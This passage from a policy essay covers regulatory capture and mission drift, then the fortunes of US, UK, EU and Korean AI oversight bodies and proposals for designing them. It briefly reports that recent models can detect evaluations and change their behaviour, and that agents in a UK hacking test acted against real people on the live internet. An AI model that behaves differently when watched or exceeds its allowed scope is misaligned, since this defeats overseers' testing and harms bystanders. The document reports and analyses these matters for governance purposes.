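Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulator. They suspect that most capture is weak, in which case abolishing the regulator would usually make things worse. A captured regulator may also just enforce existing rules feebly, which they call corrosive capture, instead of producing rules that keep out competitors, as Stigler expected. Corrosive capture seems the greater danger for a body that tests products for safety.

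The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* objects that hardly any case could meet this definition without controversy, because people disagree about the public interest. The definition suits a historian deciding whether capture happened, but a legislature overseeing an agency can't wait for proof of the industry's intent, which may emerge only in a court case years later. It should investigate when it sees warning signs, such as a commissioner who casts a deciding vote for a company and later takes a senior job in that industry.

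Requiring intent also excludes a common kind of drift. In information capture, a regulator depends on the industry for its data and trained staff, and gradually comes to see problems as the industry does, even if nobody plans it. A regulator that gets nearly all its measurements from companies cannot easily ask about anything they have not measured, and experts who all trained at the same firms will probably share the same blind spots.

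The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how this dependence can go wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees carry out much of its certification work. The agency's specialists did not fully understand the plane's new flight-control system, partly because Boeing had made it more powerful during development without making this clear to them. The system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency, so this case involved more than passive dependence. But the agency would have been harder to deceive if it had done more of its own testing. Congress tightened the rules on delegated certification in 2020.

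Carpenter and Moss's book discusses other checks, including advocates who represent consumers in an agency's proceedings, and review by courts and the White House. All of these involve people who do not depend on the industry. A ProMarket article suggests scoring agencies' decisions against an agreed index of capture, but acknowledges that no accepted measure exists and that unbiased auditors are scarce.

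### When the original job is finished

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now called the March of Dimes, in 1938 to fight polio. It paid for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's vaccine. In 1954 it organized a trial of the vaccine on 1.8 million schoolchildren, and the US government licensed it the following year. New American cases soon fell from tens of thousands a year to a handful. The charity still had about 3,100 local chapters, with volunteers skilled at raising money.

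e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the question this raised: what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once the job is done? The sociologist David Sills had studied these volunteers for a 1957 book, *The Volunteers*. He found that many already saw the Foundation as more than a polio charity, and he expected it to find another goal. In July 1958 its president, Basil O'Connor, announced that it would work to prevent birth defects. According to March of Dimes, he had been preparing the move for five years, which means he began before the vaccine trial.

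This is the standard example of goal succession. It contrasts with the Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s. After the government introduced Social Security, the movement's clubs shrank and turned increasingly to card games, dances and selling vitamins. The charity's change of goal was not mission drift, because O'Connor made it openly. He chose a goal that used the charity's experience with childhood disability and medical research, and donors who disliked it could stop giving.

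Loyalty to the mission doesn't fully explain the charity's switch from polio to birth defects. Polio was still paralysing children in poorer countries, and Rotary International and the World Health Organization, not the charity, took on worldwide eradication in the 1980s. Preventing birth defects is valuable work, but it is also a goal the charity could never finish, which would suit an organization that didn't want to lose its purpose by succeeding again.

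The charity's later move into premature birth was closer to drift. Its staff began drawing attention to the problem around 1960, and by the 1970s it was shifting grants towards intensive care for newborns, but it added prematurity to its mission statement only in 2005. The change was probably sensible, since premature birth and birth defects are closely connected. Still, for about thirty years the charity funded work that its stated mission didn't include, and a harmful drift would have looked the same from outside.

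Adopting a new goal counts as success if the old job is finished or someone else is doing it, and if the people who chose the new goal did so knowingly and could have refused it. Otherwise the organization is probably looking for work to justify its existence.

### The conflict between survival and purpose

The March of Dimes, like many long-lived organizations, survived because its leaders were willing to change its mission. A broad mandate makes such changes easier, which probably helps explain why general-purpose international organizations were so unlikely to die. But it also lets staff defend almost any activity as part of the mission. Local allies and rich funders can also put an organization's purpose at risk, as they did at the TVA and OpenAI, respectively.

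Selection makes the conflict worse over time. If 50 adaptable organizations that follow whatever support is available each had a 2% risk of death per year, and 50 strict ones that refuse to had a 6% risk, about 18 adaptable organizations and two strict ones would remain after fifty years. Nine in ten survivors would be the kind that drifts easily, so someone who copied the survivors' habits would be copying their readiness to drift.

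Founders can reduce the conflict by specifying the result they want and leaving the methods open. The telegraph union's purpose was to make national networks work together, and it didn't specify what equipment to use. Franklin's trusts did the opposite by tying the money to one kind of loan.

Someone then has to judge whether a given change affects only the organization's methods. A useful test is whether a person who cared about the founding purpose, but not about the organization's survival, would have chosen the change given what was known at the time. If so, only the methods have changed. If not, the purpose has changed too, and someone has to establish whether anyone with the authority to change it openly decided to do so.

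| Change | Would that person have chosen it? | Was there an open decision to change the purpose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph union takes on the telephone | Yes | None needed | New means |
| TVA buys less land around its reservoirs | Probably not | No | Drift |
| March of Dimes takes up birth defects | Probably not, while polio continued abroad | Yes | Open change of ends |
| OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 | Plausibly | None needed | New means, if the nonprofit stays in charge |
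| OpenAI restructures in 2025 | Disputed | No, since OpenAI maintains that its mission is the same | Depends on later decisions |

The test works badly if the founding purpose is very vague. Almost any product "benefits humanity" in some way, so OpenAI's mission rules out very little. It then helps to look for occasions when the organization gave up money, allies or growth for its purpose. If there are none after many years, either its interests have never conflicted with its purpose, which is unlikely, or it has put its interests first every time.

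The organization's staff should not be the only people who apply the test. Kirkland sincerely believed that Vanderbilt would be more Christian without its bishops, and most leaders can find a similar argument for a change that suits them. A better judge is someone who has access to the founding documents, the budget and the minutes, and whose job and income do not depend on the answer.

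## How national AI oversight bodies have fared since 2023

The United States and Britain founded their AI safety institutes in November 2023, the month Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Each institute has since changed its name, lost senior staff and come under a government led by a different party. Neither was founded with a statute of its own, whereas the EU and South Korea have given their oversight bodies a basis in law.

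### The American centre

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly its first director in February 2024 (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Raimondo soon added a head of AI safety and four other senior staff.

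President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, and Kelly left a few weeks later. The institute carried on because NIST already had the legal authority for such work. In late May the administration was planning to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), and an early draft of the announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI but still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

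The centre lost two directors in 2026. The administration hired one in April and fired them within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a new director within weeks (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). In early November the head of NIST was still acting director.

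In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August. The halt was not total, since the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. If the reports are right, the centre could still publish findings about a Chinese competitor but not about the American models that most Americans use.

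The White House has also been secretive about its part in testing. In August it finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over the key ones.

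In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move.

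The following month, two former government officials described a looser arrangement in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. They said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs the money, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget and roughly what Congress first set aside for it in 2024. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more.

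Both predictions could come true. The British institute is close to its prime minister and still publishes, so access to the head of government does not have to stop a testing body from publishing. I think the informality is the larger problem, because without a written order outsiders cannot tell who decides whether a finding is published, and Congress cannot easily tell whom to question.

### The British institute

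Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the British institute out of a taskforce it had set up earlier in 2023. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to its founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023). The institute was to test advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It would not regulate, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies would share information with it voluntarily.

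Labour won the July 2024 election under Keir Starmer. On 14 February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Andy Burnham, also from Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026 and kept the institute.

The institute has survived, but its place in government is not fully settled. Its website still puts it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but by September 2026 the minister for AI was working from the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute has reported funding of £66 million a year, consistent with the Associated Press comparison, and it had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

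Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory basis. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that legislation would make it a body at arm's length from ministers, but this has not happened. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with developing testing software that other countries' institutes now use. The paper also points out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on the goodwill of the leading laboratories.

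That goodwill depended partly on Washington. In September 2026 the White House asked the laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Until then the institute had its staff, its budget and its own government's support, but it could not count on seeing the newest models, which it exists to test. A British statute would have helped only if the companies had chosen to obey it over a White House request.

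The institute's leadership has changed more smoothly than the American centre's. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, had advised Sunak on AI, so a Labour government has kept a former adviser to a Conservative prime minister in charge.

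The AI Security Institute has also published its own mistakes. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. Staff had run one challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute published its *Incident Report* a week later, though no statute required it to.

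### The letter of November 2026 and Parliament

On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and his co-director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about companies that use AI to build their next models (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026, on the institute's site). They saw evidence that this practice was speeding up development, but were highly uncertain how far it would go. They believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

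The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons committees, and his office published all four pages. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he called the institute "a global asset" and credited Sunak with founding it. He then proposed four principles for an international agreement, including that independent experts should check how well developers manage risks.

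The institute has been slower to answer Parliament than to advise the prime minister. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet it for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter to de Zoete on 7 September that the institute had not confirmed the request until that week. The institute had then offered a date when members would be away at party conferences. Byrne's letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), asked for a reply within eight days.

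This could just be bad scheduling by a busy organisation, and one complaint is weak evidence. But the institute depends on ministers for its money and existence, while a committee can do little more than embarrass it, so it has good reason to answer the prime minister first. Committees would be most useful to the institute if a future prime minister wanted to suppress a finding, and by then it would be late to start building a relationship with them.

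### What the new mandates changed

The November 2023 announcement of the American institute gave it three jobs: to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks and address known harms.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped, or no longer listed | Standards for authenticating AI-generated content; addressing known harms in general | Work on bias, which the parent department kept |
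| Kept | Model testing, security guidelines, voluntary standards | Testing for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and loss of human control; safety research |
| Added | Assessing rivals' AI and the state of international competition; opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation; ensuring American dominance of international standards | A team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office |

The American additions go further. Testing a foreign model for hidden backdoors is still safety testing, but opposing foreign regulation is advocacy for American companies, and a regulator abroad might reasonably wonder whether a given finding came from the testing or the advocacy. The mandate also focuses the centre on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. It does not name loss of control, but does not rule it out.

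The second American renaming changed very little. SSTI, a group that follows technology policy, listed the centre's first tasks in 2025, and Texas Border Business reprinted the last ones. The current list is nearly the same, with "SI" in place of "AI". *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new term as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to change how the public sees AI. The whole federal government has adopted the term, so the second name is poor evidence about the centre itself.

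Kyle (2025) explained the change at Britain's AI Security Institute in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days after announcing it. The institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its founding paper had included bias and discrimination among the priorities for testing, but not freedom of speech. Kyle also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", though the founding paper had already included open-source systems.

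A third founding priority, societal impacts, partly survived. The 2023 paper had included persuasion and effects on democracy under that heading, along with bias. Kyle's letter mentioned neither, but in 2025 the institute's researchers helped run experiments with nearly 77,000 people on how chatbots change political opinions. Kyle also kept as a priority the risk that AI systems might cause harm without anyone misusing them, which was the subject of the directors' letter in November 2026.

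### Two readings of the renamings

Critics saw the new names as narrowing the bodies' purpose. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* highlighted the removal of "safety" and quoted Lutnick's complaint that national security had been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the American renaming "more than cosmetic" and linked it to a wider loosening of federal oversight, under which developers submit new models for review voluntarily.

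Supporters thought both bodies had survived because of their sharper focus. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the institute keeping its core mission and saw this as a sign of bipartisan support. Kyle argued that the British name matched what the public expected of such a body. A government that disliked the word "safety" could have closed either body without passing a law, and changing the name was a small concession to avoid that.

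I think the supporters are mostly right about Britain. The institute gave up one subject, which another part of government was to handle, and kept testing for the most serious dangers in its founding paper. People who thought bias was as serious as cyberattacks lost something, and can fairly ask whether the department's other programmes replaced it.

The American case is harder to judge. Testing survived the first renaming, as MacKenzie said, and the worst damage came a year later, when the centre lost two directors and reportedly stopped publishing. Neither followed from the wording of the new mandate. Both governments announced their new mandates openly, so these were deliberate changes of mission, not drift. The publishing halt is harder to classify that way, because the mandate still gives the centre the job of leading evaluations and the White House did not answer specific questions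 about the centre from the Associated Press. A body that tests models but cannot publish its findings may still be useful to officials, but it is a much weaker check on anyone.

### Bodies with a basis in law

The European Commission set up its AI Office by a decision in January 2024. The office's powers come from the AI Act, which took effect that August. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and under its timetable the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the office had about 125 staff, who worked on much more than testing models.

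The EU's AI Act protects the AI Office's duties more than the office itself. Legally, the powers belong to the Commission, which could reorganize the office or move its staff but could not drop the duties in the Act without the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. In November 2025, when the Commission wanted to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, it had to propose a new law and get both to approve it.

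The power to demand a model also has limits. It applies mainly to models that developers offer in Europe, whereas the British institute often sees a model before anyone can buy it. Even an inspector with full access may be fooled, because recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, as Tony Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Rost also rated six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and the British institute, and suggested that good institutional design does more for a body's resilience than for its legitimacy. The ratings are one person's judgement, so this is only a hypothesis.

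South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a government-funded electronics research institute. A month later, parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which allows but does not require the science minister to run such an institute. The Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung, from the rival party, won the election that June. The institute continued under Lee. The Act cannot explain why the institute survived the change of government, because it took effect only in January 2026. Support from both parties may explain it, since both voted for the Act.

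| Body | Legal basis | Funding | Who appoints the head | Duty to publish | Power to obtain models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | No statute of its own; part of NIST | $10 million a year | Commerce Department | None in its mandate | None; voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute; part of a ministry | About £66 million a year | The government | None in law | None; voluntary agreements |
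| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | EU budget | European Commission | The Commission must list the models it classes as posing systemic risk, but need not publish test results | Yes, backed by fines |
| South Korean institute | The AI Basic Act permits it | Government research funds | ETRI | None in the Act's article on the institute | None in that article |

No law protects the heads of the four from dismissal, and none of the four has to publish its test results. Britain and several other countries also share methods through an international network of such institutes, but the network gives its members no additional legal protection.

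### How much the law has mattered so far

The British institute has survived two changes of prime minister, only one of which brought a different party to power. The American centre has also survived a change of party. Neither body was set up by statute. In Lewis's study of American agencies, this kind of turnover raised the risk that an agency would be ended, and having a statute lowered it.

The British and American bodies may have survived more because each new government found them useful than because of the law. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, Starmer's ministers wanted help with security and crime, and Burnham wanted expert backing for an international agreement. In the United States, the centre could help the Trump administration assess Chinese models. Each government could find its own reason to keep the staff and their skills, even if it cared little for its predecessor's.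 The simpler explanation may be that both bodies were cheap, since closing an office that costs $10 million saves very little.

These cases don't show that a statute is useless, because no AI oversight body with a statute behind it has yet faced a government that wanted to abolish it. Ursula von der Leyen has led the European Commission for as long as the EU's AI Office has existed, and South Korea's law was not yet in force when the country's government changed.

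Over so short a time, the survival of all four bodies is not much better evidence of durability than the survival of one. They have existed for about 11 years between them. If they had the same half-life as the agencies in Lewis's study, about 18 years, the chance of all four surviving this long would be about 65%. With a half-life of only 10 years, it would still be about 47%. The American centre also counts as surviving by Lewis's definition, despite two new names and some new functions, because it is still at NIST. If the rest of its staff followed the three officials to the White House, it might no longer count as surviving, even if it ran much the same tests.

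Usefulness protects a body only while its findings are welcome. The British directors' warning helped the case of a prime minister who had already promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for his year leading the G20 group of large economies. A finding that threatened a large investment, or contradicted a minister's assurance that a system was safe, would be a much harder test, and the institute would have no legal protection.

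## Designing a national AI oversight body that keeps its purpose

An oversight body's purpose is most at risk when a new government takes office. No design removes that risk, but even a modest reduction matters a great deal over many changes of government.

### The odds over five changes of government

In an invented example, each change of government carries a 25% risk that an oversight body will lose its mission. Its chance of keeping the mission through five changes is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. If better design cuts the risk to 10%, the chance rises to about 59%. The party in the White House changed five times between 2001 and 2025. In Britain, where the governing party has changed about once a decade since 1945, five changes would take about fifty years.

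Founding several bodies with the same mission also improves the odds that at least one keeps it. If three bodies each have a 24% chance of keeping it and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 56% (1 − 0.76³).

The risks to the three bodies would probably not be independent, though. Three bodies under one government all face the same election. Bodies in three countries still depend on the same few companies for access to models, and a single request from the White House can interrupt that access. We can see how much this matters by splitting the 25% risk into a shared part, which affects all three bodies at once, and a separate part for each body.

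| Shared risk at each change | Each body's separate risk | Chance that at least one of three keeps its mission through five changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 56% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 46% |
| 20% | 6.25% | 32% |
| 25% | None | 24% |

Each body on its own has a 24% chance in every row. If the bodies share all of their risk, three are no safer than one, so extra bodies help most when they have different hosts, funders and data sources.

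### A mission in law and a head with a fixed term

A mission written into statute gives objectors a text to cite, as the Rule of St Benedict does for monks. Lewis's study is good evidence that agencies with a statute last longer. The evidence that a statute also protects an agency's purpose is much weaker, and that protection depends heavily on the statute's wording.

The AI Security and Innovation Act is a bill that would give the American centre its first statute. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have the centre both measure risks from AI and support American leadership in developing it. A director could spend nearly all the money on the second task and still obey the law. A safer mandate would state one result, such as finding out whether advanced AI systems can cause serious harm and reporting it, and leave the methods to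 the staff.

A statute can also let officials narrow a mission without openly deciding to. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate the largest developers, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The official in charge could raise that threshold by regulation but could not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer operations, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

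The idea of fixed terms comes from central banks and independent commissions. The evidence for them is weak, and since the *Slaughter* decision a term offers little protection to an American official who exercises executive power. Britain has no such constitutional obstacle. With a single term of about seven years and no reappointment, the head would have no reason to please a minister to win another term, but a poor head would stay longer.

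Directors can also resign before their terms end, as one director of the American centre did after three months. A law can limit the damage by having a named deputy take over automatically, with full powers, until a successor takes office. Otherwise a government can weaken the body just by leaving the top job empty.

### Money that does not depend on one yearly vote

Multi-year funding and levies are cheaper substitutes for an endowment. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) proposes a true endowment, which donors could never take back, for an independent research institute with about 14 scholars and a $12 million annual budget. At a 4% payout, the endowment would have to be $300 million, which a few rich donors could provide. The British AI Security Institute would need about £1.65 billion at the same payout rate.

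A levy on developers could pay for testing on that scale. The July FRONTIER Act defines a "very large" developer partly as one that has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Five companies that only just met this threshold would together spend about $16.7 billion a year. A 0.5% levy on that spending would raise about $83 million, roughly the British institute's budget.

The evidence that such income protects a body is poor, and the risk of capture is especially high when five companies provide all the money. Parliament or Congress can reduce that risk by fixing the rate in law and having the tax authority collect the money, so no company can threaten to withhold its share.

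In the United States, founders also need to distinguish authorization from appropriation. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million a year, double the centre's current funding, but an authorization only permits Congress to provide the money later. Rob Reich, a political philosopher who worked at the institute until January 2025, recalled in Reich (2025), *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, that it had started on what was "basically couch change" left in the Commerce Department's budget. Stanford University paid his salary. The Office of Technology Assessment closed for lack of an appropriation, so an advance appropriation covering three to five years would be worth more than a generous authorization.

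### Findings that the public can see

A duty to publish gives outsiders the evidence to judge whether a body has drifted from its purpose. No study has measured how such a duty affects whether a body survives or keeps its purpose. The main argument for one is that the American centre recently, according to reports, stopped publishing its findings on leading models without breaking any law.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would not prevent that. Under the House Science Committee's text, the director "may" publish an evaluation. Information a company provides would stay secret unless the company consented to its release, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. The text is unclear on whether the centre's own test results count as company information. If they do, a company could block the publication of results showing that it failed.

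A stronger rule would require the body to publish a summary of every test within, say, 60 days. If the head withheld one, the body would still have to announce that the test took place and who withheld the result, and send the full version to a legislative committee. A determined minister could still suppress a result, but the public would know it had been withheld.

Publishing some test results would help people who want to build weapons, and companies may share less with the body if they expect bad publicity. The duty to publish could also fail without anyone noticing if staff wrote bland summaries or stopped running tests that might embarrass someone, so there is reason to let outsiders check what the body chose not to test.

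### Legal power to obtain models

Monastic visitors can question every member of a house and inspect its accounts. The equivalent for an AI tester is a legal right to obtain a developer's models, including those used only internally, and the records of how they were tested. The British institute's loss of access and the failures in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX make a fairly strong case for this power.

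In the United States this power conflicts with independence, because under *Slaughter* the president could dismiss the head of an agency that held it. One solution is to give the Commerce Secretary the power to demand a model, and have a separate body with no enforcement powers test it and publish the result. A hostile secretary could refuse to make the demand, but the testers could at least report publicly that they had asked for it.

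A right of access achieves little without people to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies each released a major model every two months, that each model took eight people six weeks to test, and that each tester cost $300,000 a year in total. The body would need about 32 testers, who would use up almost all of CAISI's $10 million a year, leaving little for computing power.

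The power is also weaker abroad, since a British law cannot easily force an American company to hand over a model it does not sell in Britain.

### Visitors from abroad

Inspection by foreign peers is the measure taken most directly from the monasteries. Every two years, staff from the institutes of two other countries could spend a week or two interviewing employees, reading the budget and repeating a sample of tests. They could also give the host's staff a model with planted faults and count how many they found. The inspectors would report to the legislature as well as to the minister.

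The research on monastic visitation is weak, but Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for the economy and public finances, is a closer precedent. The law requires an outside review of the office at least every five years. Kevin Page, Canada's former parliamentary budget officer, led the first in 2014, and the OECD carried out the next in 2020.

Foreign inspectors would see sensitive material, so both governments would have to agree on security clearances. The AI Security and Innovation Act would help a little, since it allows the American centre to share information and exchange staff with similar institutes, except those in countries that US law treats as adversaries. Inspectors from peer institutes may also be lenient with a host that will inspect them next, or share its blind spots. Adding an inspector from another field, such as aviation or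 nuclear safety, would reduce both problems.

### Staff who can stay, and rules for those who leave

A testing body can offer a technical career in which people win promotion without becoming managers or leaving for a company, though it cannot bind its staff for life as an abbey does. Pay also matters. The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. Many of them could earn more at an AI company, and 15 people are far too few to test every major model.

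Limits on moves to industry are meant to keep staff from going easy on a future employer. There is little direct evidence that they work. They also discourage recruits, some of whom may see government work as a step towards a job at an AI laboratory. The body could pay departing staff to wait. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people a year leave for AI companies and each receives £120,000 to stay out of the industry for twelve months. The total of £1.2 million would be under 2% of the British institute's budget.

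The rules should cover board members and advisers too. Matt Clifford, who chairs the public research funder ARIA, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (September 2026), the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him stand aside from particular decisions.

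### Work that ministries need every week

Technical treaty organizations have tended to last, probably in part because their members relied on their services. A national body could make itself useful in the same way by testing AI products before ministries buy them, or by warning the cybersecurity agency about newly discovered weaknesses. It should have several such clients, because the Office of Technology Assessment had only Congress to defend it.

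Service work for ministries could take over, as parish work did among the Austrian Cistercians. An AI institute could become a helpdesk for government software while nobody studies the most dangerous models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help set requirements for government purchases of testing services, but warn it against leading the adoption of AI across the public sector. Limiting the share of staff time that ministries can claim, perhaps to a third, would protect the rest of the work.

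### The proposals before the US Congress

None of the American proposals has become law, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The proposals divide the work of oversight quite differently.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests or assesses models | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In the House since July; a revised version followed | Private organizations with a government licence | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order (July version) |
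| MONITOR Act | In the Senate since 3 December | Private verification organizations | The regulator, whose approval every advanced model needs |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; revisions promised | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
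| AI Security and Innovation Act | A House committee approved it in June | The existing centre, by voluntary agreement | Nobody |

All five rely on the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can replace at any time. A new president could therefore change how any of them works without asking Congress.

The FRONTIER Act began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), but on the design points here, the bill got weaker between its June draft and its July version. The July version gives rulemaking to a new under secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that this post exists only through one line in the list of definitions.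 The bill provides no appropriation or special hiring power for the post, yet requires several major sets of rules within 180 days. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the existing centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

The July text is better on conflicts of interest. Private assessors would have to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry, and would lose their licences if that independence lapsed or their methods became obsolete. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, did not formally join her. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version sets no binding federal safety standards but leaves stronger state laws in place.

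Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Licensing gives companies a reason to want a well-staffed regulator, since delays would cost them sales. It also gives a president a powerful tool for rewarding and punishing companies, so publishing the reasons for each decision matters more under this proposal than under the others.

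The SAFE AI Act would give government the most direct view of the models and let the American centre limit how fast developers increase the models' capabilities. Evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to see problems the way its staff do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces the same risk with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and it moves them after several years. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes plans for civil penalties and for letting states go further, and lists one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.

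The bill's timing is a weakness that better wording elsewhere cannot fix. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it became law in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, four months before the next presidential term. A new president might then inherit an agency that had antagonized the companies but had hardly any results to show the public.

Anthropic's draft would make oversight the hardest to redirect but also the hardest to use. A court would decide whether to block a model and would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, which would protect a company from a vindictive president. But the department could never set standards for the evaluators or define what counts as safe. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects self-certified auditors to compete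 by offering low prices and undemanding audits. After the draft leaked, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

The AI Security and Innovation Act is narrower than the others and has advanced further in Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee had approved it. The bill would give the centre a basis in law, but its authority would expire after five years. It would not give the director a fixed term or the centre the power to obtain a model.

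### A statute for the British institute

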